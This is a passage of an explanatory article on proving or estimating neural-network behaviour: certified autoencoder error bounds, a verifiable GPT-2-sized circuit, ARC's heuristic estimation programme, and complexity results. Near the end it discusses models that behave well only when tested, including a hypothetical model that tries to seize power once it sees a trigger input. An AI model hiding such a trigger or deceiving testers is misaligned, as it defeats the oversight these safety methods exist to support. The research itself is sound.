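These figures probably overstate the danger from real paraphrases. A box that contains the activations of several sentences also contains many points that no sentence produces, and the search could pick any of them. In the paper's main example, a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, the search removed all four biology features from the top eight by picking a point in the box, but it did not find a sentence that produces that point.

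On the other hand, a search can miss the worst point, so the true overlap in the box may be even lower. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff define δ-equivalence. A transcoder T is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer M on a region H if

|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H,

where the limit applies separately to each number in the output. For an autoencoder, which is supposed to return its own input, h takes the place of M(h). The search for bad points shows that δ must be at least a certain size, and a verifier proves that some larger δ is enough. The smallest valid δ lies between the two.

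In GPT-2, the verifier certified a δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1. The limits were much larger in later layers, partly because the verifier became less precise, but the search also found larger errors there. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than autoencoders, which have the easier task of copying their input.

Size was not the main obstacle to checking a single layer, since Ladner and Althoff also certified limits for a Llama autoencoder with 131,072 features. At layer 1, with minor paraphrases, the search found a typical error of 0.055 and the verifier certified a typical limit of 0.225.

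They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalizes the size of the whole set of possible errors. This reduced the certified limit by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used about 14 features per input instead of 74, but it reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less well.

The improvement is large, but the median limit was still about 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 in each direction from the centre. The certificate therefore allows the reconstruction to be wrong by about 70 times the distance that the activations could move. Because the definition of equivalence works for any δ, people must decide how small δ has to be before they trust the features, and this δ seems too large.

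The verifier can also guarantee that particular features stay in the top 20. It calculates the highest and lowest value each feature can take in the box. A feature in the original top 20 is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the 20 passed this test.

This instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should show different features when the model behaves differently. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to the model, but their certificates can't separate the two causes.

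The certificates also don't combine into a statement about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box separately, from activations they had recorded at that layer. They did not prove that every input in one layer's box leads to a point inside the next layer's box, and the activations from a paraphrase they never tried could fall outside all of the boxes. They propose to close this gap by showing that each block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they used were about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would loosen the limits on δ, so the model itself may need to be retrained to be less sensitive.

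### Building a model that a solver can check

Another option is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) did this with a model the size of GPT-2, on the task of choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation.

Somani first simplified the model's mathematics. Its attention function and neurons were built from straight-line pieces, and further training removed all 25 layer normalization steps with little effect on its predictions. He then searched for a small circuit that always gave the right answer. The circuits from two early searches got all 256 of their new test prompts right, but the circuit from the final search got one of its 512 new prompts wrong. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that passed included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

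Somani therefore built a circuit instead of finding one. He used a search to find short programs that select which earlier tokens to attend to, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with these programs. When he retrained the whole model, it learned to do the task without them, so he trained only the weights that carry information through the two heads. One of the heads was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections: from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output.

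For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four things about this circuit:

- It always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice.
- Each connection is necessary, since deleting it changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final activations changes by up to 0.01.

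Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would check every claim except the last, which covers infinitely many possible changes. The proof of that claim is short because the last step of the simplified model is linear. If the right mark leads by a margin m, and w is the difference between the two marks' output weights, then changing each activation by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. The choice cannot change as long as m is larger than that. For example, a lead of 3 and a sum of 200 would allow changes of just under 0.015. The smallest ε that Somani certified was 0.01515, and checking all four properties took 67 seconds.

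The proofs cover the modified circuit, not the original model's attention. They compare only the two quotation marks, although the model could score some other token higher. They also cover only the listed prompts, and Somani records an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Even on the listed prompts, the model has other ways to do the task. When Somani switched off both program heads in the full model, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

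## Can a network's failure rate be estimated without running it?

Proofs about neural networks have so far covered only small networks, single layers or fixed lists of prompts, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. ARC's researchers have dropped this worst-case requirement and want to write a program that calculates a network's failure rate from its weights. The program's answer would be supported by an argument but not guaranteed to be correct.

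ARC illustrates the idea with a trained detector, C, that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a developer studies C and learns that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model and of the input distribution makes the three independent. The rate of catastrophes is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

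A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this rate directly. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million, and someone who understood why each condition holds might need fewer.

The estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent. Suppose that the second and third conditions both hold on one in a thousand of the inputs that satisfy the first. The true rate is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

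### Explanations that later evidence can overturn

ARC uses the term "heuristic explanation" for reasoning that presumes the parts of a system are unrelated until somebody finds a relationship. Mathematicians often reason this way. To estimate how often 0 appears among the digits of π, they treat the digits as random and guess one time in ten, although proving this is extremely hard.

A heuristic explanation differs from a proof most clearly in how it treats the unexplained parts of the network. In the earlier example, the right answer led by 8 points, but three unexplained parts could each subtract up to 3. Because they could subtract 9 points in total, the proof had to count the input as an error. A heuristic explanation might instead treat each part as equally likely to add or subtract 3 points, independently of the others. The network then fails only if all three subtract, so the input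 counts as 7/8 correct.

ARC has produced a heuristic explanation of the network that picks the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound show how much understanding it contains. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a measure called surprise accounting:

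total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on the side someone named in advance. An explanation adds bits for each detail that happened to fit, and removes bits by making the behaviour more likely.

ARC works through an example with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. The circuit's top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results.

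With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits of surprise, for a total of about 106 bits across all 256 outputs.

In the first layer, each input has a NOT gate in exactly one of the two halves, while in later layers the NOT gates are in the same places in both halves. This makes the halves slightly more likely to give different results, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78.1%. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

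| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the full explanation depends on it. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying its negation, so there is probably no better explanation. This explanation is a proof, but not every explanation has to be one. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation may be that the output looks random.

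### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting grades explanations but doesn't set a standard for how accurate an estimate should be. In 2025, ARC adopted random sampling as that standard. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, if given suitable advice about the particular network.

Let M be a network design with a detector attached, so that its output is a single number, and let θ be the weights. The estimator G receives the weights, a piece of advice π and a tolerance ε. In ARC's first version of the principle, four things must hold:

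- The advice is short, meaning at most a constant times the length of θ.
- G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- The squared error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
- G is "mechanistic".

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 runs and take no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor.

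This version has a loophole, because the advice could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. The advice has to be fixed first, and G must then estimate the network's average output for a random context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

For a language model, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. There are far too many possible first halves for the advice to list an answer for each, so it has to contain information about how the network works.

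ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer gave a working rule that a mechanistic estimate should never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and a rough argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would keep the prediction of 0 for every input that hasn't been tested.

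That seemingly perverse answer follows from ARC's belief that if the network always outputs 1, it does so for a reason, which the advice should include. The rule is meant for models that behave well whenever someone tests them. Winer applies it to a model's components too, since a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples might also fail to hold on other inputs.

An estimator that obeys this rule might still match sampling. Take a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50%. The difference may arise because several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. The advice can describe this, and G can calculate its effect. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice can then identify the ten bits, and G can check every setting.

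If G can check only 512 settings in the time allowed, it assumes the rest are half ones and half zeros, which is only slightly more accurate than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling. ARC expects such an estimator to do much better on trained networks, which contain more structure, but this is a hope that does not follow from the principle.

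### Learning the advice during training

Advice is only useful if it can be found, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. The training algorithm T turns a string of random choices s into weights. The principle requires an explaining algorithm E that turns the same s into advice and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The estimator's error only has to match that of sampling on average over s and c.

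In practice, E would run alongside training. If it used as much computation as training, producing the model would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

Winer's argument for watching the training process comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights could hide its workings this well, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but an observer who had recorded the structure as it formed would still know what was there.

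Wrong labels could only loosen the bounds that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved. In ARC's method, however, G does not check the advice, so wrong advice can make the estimate wrong without any warning. Checking the advice could multiply the running time by the number of weights, which ARC thinks is impractical. ARC relies instead on a guarantee that the training and explaining algorithms together produce accurate estimates on average.

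ARC has tried to learn advice in one simple case, where the network has a very wide hidden layer and training changes only the second layer of weights. The advice is a set of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm can learn these coefficients alongside the weights. The estimator must then add up an infinite series built from them. In November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force for extremely wide hidden layers but was still looking for a method efficient enough for narrower ones.

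### Passing a distribution through the network

Networks with random weights are easier because they have no learned structure and so need no advice. ARC's method for them, cumulant propagation, calculates how the whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, instead of running individual inputs through the network.

Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

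Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons compute a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and a third computes ReLU(a − b). The task is to find the third neuron's average output.

1. When z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), or 0.399σ. The means of a and b are therefore both 0.399.
2. The mean of a² is 0.5, because the ReLU removes half of the distribution. The variance of a is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341, and so is the variance of b.
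3. Subtracting b from a gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so the standard deviation is 0.826.
4. Treating a − b as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

The exact answer is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because a − b is not Gaussian. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, for instance, when both inputs are negative. The fourth cumulant of a − b, written κ₄, is 0.559, and including it changes the estimate to

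0.329 × (1 − κ₄/(24σ⁴)) = 0.313,

which is 11% too high.

The approximation improves quickly with width. If the last neuron added 128 such terms and subtracted 128 others, its input would be very nearly Gaussian, and the fourth-cumulant correction would be about 0.04%.

In a real network, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so the method also has to track how they vary together. If two Gaussian neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance r, their covariance after the ReLU is approximately r/4 + r²/(4π). For r = 0.1 this gives 0.0258, which is correct to four decimal places. The covariance between different neurons is usually small in a wide network, so a few terms of this series are enough. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which isn't small, so the algorithm calculates variances in another way.

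### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm that beats sampling. Their networks are MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs, in which the inputs and every layer have the same width, n.

The algorithm tracks every cumulant up to some order K. A higher K gives a better estimate but takes more computation, since a layer of width n has about n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants. At width 256, that is nearly 17 million third-order cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which makes the calculation faster by a factor of about n when K is at least 3.

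For an error of about ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so it takes time proportional to n²/ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The researchers proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, if ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The ReLU is not a polynomial, but they expect the proof to extend to it, and they used it in their main experiments.

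For ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases, they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. They did even better at estimating the probability of rare outputs. According to ARC, sampling with N runs is almost useless for probabilities well below 1/N, but with similar computation the algorithm sometimes had a relative error under 30% at probabilities around 1/(100N). With the computation of 10,000 runs, for example, that would mean estimating a probability of one in a million to within 30%.

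These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling did, because ARC made little effort to adapt them to the hardware.

Depth is a more serious problem because errors build up as the calculation moves through the layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the squared error eight times as large when K is 3. The advantage over sampling is therefore certain only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

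The method also relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC hopes that advice could identify which cumulants to track.

ARC eventually wants to train models on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster, but a loss based on a mechanistic estimate could still include the disaster's probability. In a first test, the researchers used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

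### Rare outputs of trained transformers

In 2024, before ARC concentrated on random networks, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained transformers. They chose tokens that a model would almost never rank first and estimated how often it would rank them first on random inputs.

One of Wu and Hilton's approaches was importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a word found in one prompt in a million. A tester can put the word in every test prompt, measure the failure rate, and divide it by a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely.

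Their other approach was to run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to the activations just before the output, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token. One version split each activation vector into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs gave a million combinations.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. It has to run the model, and it works only if the search finds the kind of inputs that cause the failure. David Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, regards the experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach, because the method based on presuming independence did worse than the importance sampling baseline. Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans.

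### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. ARC said its methods break down as networks get deeper and that it was confident others could improve them.

Each contest entry is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. The contest allows any method, including sampling, and contestants may have language models write their code. AIcrowd counts the arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computation budget used, and lower scores are better. The multiplier has a minimum so that an inaccurate entry can't win by using very little computation.

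The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set a budget of 272 billion operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs, and offered $50,000 in prizes.

Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, compiled the published methods with help from a language model:

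| Method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | about 6.5 |
| Chosen inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 |
| Mechanistic estimate (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |
| Mechanistic estimate with a learned part (Pepper) | 19.5 |

Sampling dominated the contest, but reading the weights was still of some use. Team Puffi's better entry ran the network on inputs spread very evenly in all directions, which gives a more accurate average than the same number of random inputs. It then corrected the result with a mechanistic calculation of the first nine layers, which reduced the error by a further 17.6%.

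The team's purely mechanistic entry replaced the full set of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed summary. In a test on 30 networks, it had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but about eight times the error of sampling at evenly spread inputs. Pepper (2026), whose entry lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained a small component to correct the estimate at each layer. This reduced the error of the underlying calculation by a factor of 4.8.

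Depth explains much of the result. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a thread on the contest's forum, compares a simple mechanistic estimate with sampling at different widths and depths. The mechanistic estimate beat sampling at every width in 12-layer networks. The two were about equal at 32 layers for width 256, but did not become equal until at least 48 layers for width 1,024.

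For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that this was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The phase offered another $100,000 and closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

The change seems to have helped. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry based on third-order cumulants that was in about tenth place while the phase was still open. The entry used only a quarter of the budget and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, which can't be compared with the first phase's scores because the networks and budget were different.

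These scores come from the public leaderboards, but the prizes depend on scores from a fresh set of networks. The published methods are also an unrepresentative sample. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that jamesrahenry later updated, one participant found 864 graded entries that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public description. The organizers removed two unusually good scores from the top of the first leaderboard, and nobody has publicly explained how those entries worked.

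### Which facts need an explanation?

Studying random networks avoids the part of ARC's programme that Matolcsi doubts most, which is explaining what a trained network has learned. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of the history of the United States, and nothing inside the network explains it further. An explanation of the network has to accept some such facts as given.

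But if it can accept any regularity in the training data, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which would hide what ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate the two kinds of fact.

Matolcsi also worried that an algorithm that looks for the best explanation might waste computation on theories the model never used. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. The algorithm might then run out of computation rediscovering Newton's theory before it finds a hidden plan to deceive. ARC would need a way to direct the search towards what matters, and he did not think it had one.

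ARC changed its position in 2026 and now aims to explain everything a network computes, accepting facts without explanation only when they concern the data. It prefers the simplest set of facts from which it can derive the network's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to be a good starting point, but "This model always behaves well" would be a poor one because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

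ARC also no longer plans to rank facts by importance. A network with a trillion weights would have one explanation of roughly the same size, good enough to answer typical questions. The explanation could leave out unimportant details because the estimator would handle them by using more computation.

This plan is clearer than the older one but requires much more. Under the older plan, a partial explanation might have been enough if it covered the dangerous behaviour. ARC now needs a nearly complete account of the network's structure, which it has yet to produce for any trained network of practical interest.

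### Rare events in real data

Matolcsi's objections to estimating rare events apply even if ARC can explain the network. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. That correlation depends on the users, so studying the network might not reveal it.

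ARC's usual answer was that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, that pattern is somewhere in its weights, and the explanation should include it. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what "knowing as much as the model" means and still could not explain it. He also doubts that a model has any useful knowledge of how often strange prompts will make it misbehave.

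By mid-2026, ARC's more specific answer was that the estimator can learn the input distribution from data, as long as it analyses the network mechanistically. Winer accepts that developers have to learn about the inputs from samples, because nobody can deduce from a network how often people ask for help with homework. He thinks this is safe because nature has not been optimized to fool anyone, whereas training might produce a model that does fool people.

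A simple calculation shows what this could gain. Suppose the input is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is really 0, and the network fails whenever the input exceeds 4. This happens about 3 times in 100,000, so 1,000 samples will probably contain no failures. But averaging the same samples typically gives the mean to within about 0.03, and the failure rate calculated from the fitted Gaussian is then typically off by about 13%.

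The gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If real inputs had slightly more extreme values than a Gaussian, the estimate could be far too low, and 1,000 samples might not be enough to detect the difference. Prompts to a language model don't follow a simple formula like this. Winer suggests describing them with a generative model, but says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

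Even a perfect estimate might not help with a model that misbehaves only when it receives a particular signal. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, of a model that behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, and then tries to seize power. Any distribution of test inputs chosen beforehand would give those factors an astronomically small probability. The estimated rate of catastrophe would be correct for that distribution but almost zero, so training the model to reduce it would have almost no effect. ARC agreed that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

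He also asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in a particular threat. The reply could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways. ARC does not need a precise answer to every such question, but its estimates must be reliable enough that training a model to lower the estimated risk also lowers the actual risk.

### From random networks to trained ones

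In the full plan, as Winer describes it, the estimator would use the advice and a description of the likely inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and further training would reduce that probability. The plan would also need a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, which Winer considers its most neglected part.

ARC has working estimators for several kinds of random system but no general way to write advice. Its best idea is to use compression. A trained network looks very unusual among networks with random weights, but it might look typical of some more structured distribution. The advice would describe that distribution, and the estimator could then treat the network as a random sample from it, much as cumulant propagation does now. ARC doubts that this works in its simplest form, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard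 to reverse.

Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of converting structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

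## Why do guarantees weaken as networks grow?

ARC works on estimates because it thinks that proofs about large networks will not succeed. The results so far fit that view. The table lists them roughly from the smallest network to the largest, with random testing for comparison:

| Network | Work | Guarantee | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers, about 8,300 weights | Gross and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 95.3% | All 16.8 million |
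| Largest of twenty numbers, same design | Gross and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 88.4% | All, at least 10³⁶ |
| Modular addition, MLP with 512 neurons | Yip and colleagues | Error in the MLP's output below 48% to 70% of the signal | All 3,481 |
| Vision networks with 8 to 72 parts | Hadad and colleagues | A circuit's output stays close to the network's | Small regions around a few images |
| Story model, 33 million parameters | *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Informative within an MLP layer, vacuous for the whole model | Particular texts |
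| Modified model the size of GPT-2 | Somani | A circuit picks the right one of two quotation marks | 1,280 listed prompts |
| Single layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Ladner and Althoff | A limit on an autoencoder's error, often a loose one | Boxes around paraphrases of a sentence |
| Any size | Random testing | Failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Inputs like those in 3,000 clean tests |

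The larger networks in the table also have vaguer tasks, so the table can't show that size alone weakens the guarantees. A good story, for example, is harder to define than the largest of four numbers. But guarantees also weaken when the task stays the same, as they did for the largest-number networks with longer inputs and for the later layers of GPT-2.

At least four problems weaken guarantees as networks grow: errors that nobody can show to cancel without a lot of computation, features that share neurons, the computational difficulty of searching for bad inputs, and the size of the explanation.

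### Errors that might not cancel

Suppose an explanation of a 30-layer network is slightly wrong at every layer, by 0.01 on a scale where a typical activation is 1. If each layer can double the error it receives, the layer-by-layer recursion from the crosscoder proof gives

error after L layers ≤ 0.01 × (2ᴸ − 1).

If each layer adds an error of at most 0.01 and can double the error it receives, the total error can reach about 10 after 10 layers and about 10.7 million after 30. If the layers pass errors on without enlarging them, the total after 30 layers is at most 0.3. If the errors are also independent and as likely to be negative as positive, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √30, or about 0.05.

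The limit of 10.7 million and an actual error near 0.05 can both be correct for the same network. A layer that doubles an error in one direction may shrink it in most others, so real errors rarely grow at the maximum rate. But a proof can use the smaller figure only if it also shows why the errors don't lie in the directions that the layers amplify.

Gross and colleagues measured what this costs in the network that picks the largest of four numbers. Its attention table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs have to avoid multiplying them together. The researchers took the strongest patterns out of each matrix, which left four matrices that looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, these remainders changed the difference between two numbers' raw attention scores by at most 1.85. That is small, because the raw score rises by about 7 when a number increases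 by 1. The limit they could prove depended on the method:

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest change | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then use the product's largest stretch | 10.7 |
| Use the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 |
| Combine limits on each matrix's rows | 97 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest stretch is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four remainders, these stretches multiply to about 30, but the product of the matrices stretches no vector by more than 7.6. It could reach 30 only if each matrix turned the vector it stretches most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In matrices that look random, these directions don't line up, but the only way the researchers knew to confirm this was to multiply the matrices.

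The limit of 2,732 is about six times the difference between the raw scores for 0 and 63, so a proof that used it couldn't show that the network attends to the largest number. Approximating each matrix separately therefore led to a trivial bound on accuracy. Combining limits on the rows takes similarly little computation and gives a better bound. The proof with an average accuracy bound of 31.6% used this method.

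Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the calculation in his proofs deals with error terms, and very little with the idealized network. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. Describing growth is enough to explain how it is possible, but proving that a particular person will grow also requires showing that nothing in the body acts as a poison, even in tiny doses.

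In an example from ARC, one neuron in an image recognition network detects curves and passes the signal to a later neuron. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves would require ruling out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

### Features that share neurons

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This can work because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In 1,024 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is typically about 0.03. To prove that no two of 10,000 such directions overlap by much more, a computer has to check about 50 million pairs. Gross said that a much faster check would require solving open problems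 in theoretical computer science.

A computer can easily make 50 million comparisons, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of features. The 16 million features of the GPT-4 autoencoder form about 128 trillion pairs.

The result of the check may also be too weak to use. Among the 10,000 random directions, the largest overlap is about 0.18. If 20 features are active at equal strength, a proof that uses only this figure must allow for interference of 19 × 0.18, or 3.4 times the strength of the feature being read. Typical interference is much smaller, about √19 × 0.03, or 0.14 times that strength.

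Checking pairs takes far more computation when the features interact through a whole model. Gross estimated that a crosscoder proof would need about as many runs of the model as the square of the number of features, plus a pass of the dataset through roughly two layers. Brute force needs one run for each token in the dataset. If each check takes as much computation as running the model on one token, the proof saves work only for datasets larger than these:

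- 1,536 features: about 2.4 million tokens
- 131,072 features: about 17 billion tokens
- 16 million features: about 256 trillion tokens

Gross acknowledged that a crosscoder might not save any computation. He starts with pairs of features, but the proof may have to check triples where three features interact.

The problem would be much easier if every layer were linear, because any number of layers would then reduce to a single matrix. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream 1,000 wide, computing a full table with an entry for every pair of tokens takes about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics chip can do in well under a second.

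ReLUs prevent this because each one can be on or off, so a layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each corresponding to a different matrix. Small leftover terms can change which neurons are on, so a proof that uses no other information about those terms has to consider every pattern they could produce. Gross agreed with Filan that this amounts to running the network on every input, which helps explain why nonlinear layers are so hard to compress. Yip and colleagues were able to compress one MLP because they found a single formula that described its neurons, but nobody has found such a formula for the neurons of a language model.

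### What the hardness theorems say

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Finding an input that produces a forbidden output is hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

A network of these gates can evaluate any logical formula, though the full proof also has to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A method that quickly found bad inputs for every network could therefore quickly find true/false values that satisfy any formula that can be satisfied. Many problems in scheduling and cryptography can be rewritten as this problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves it.

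Running a network on one bad input is enough to show that it is unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that a network has no bad inputs. Most theorists believe that the complexity classes NP and coNP differ. If they do, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, however well people understand them.

Finding circuits is also hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study problems such as finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as an MLP on one input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and some others are even harder. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is especially difficult, because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues found that many of these problems stay hard for shallow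 networks, and that fast algorithms can't reliably find approximate solutions either.

Allowing some probability of error doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied functions with d yes-or-no inputs and looked for the smallest set of inputs that determines the output with a given probability when the rest are random. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. Returning every input already gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest useful one, so this guarantee would be hardly better.

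A more modest goal is feasible. A quasi-minimal circuit works and contains at least one part that it can't do without, though it may also contain many useless parts. Binary search can find one:

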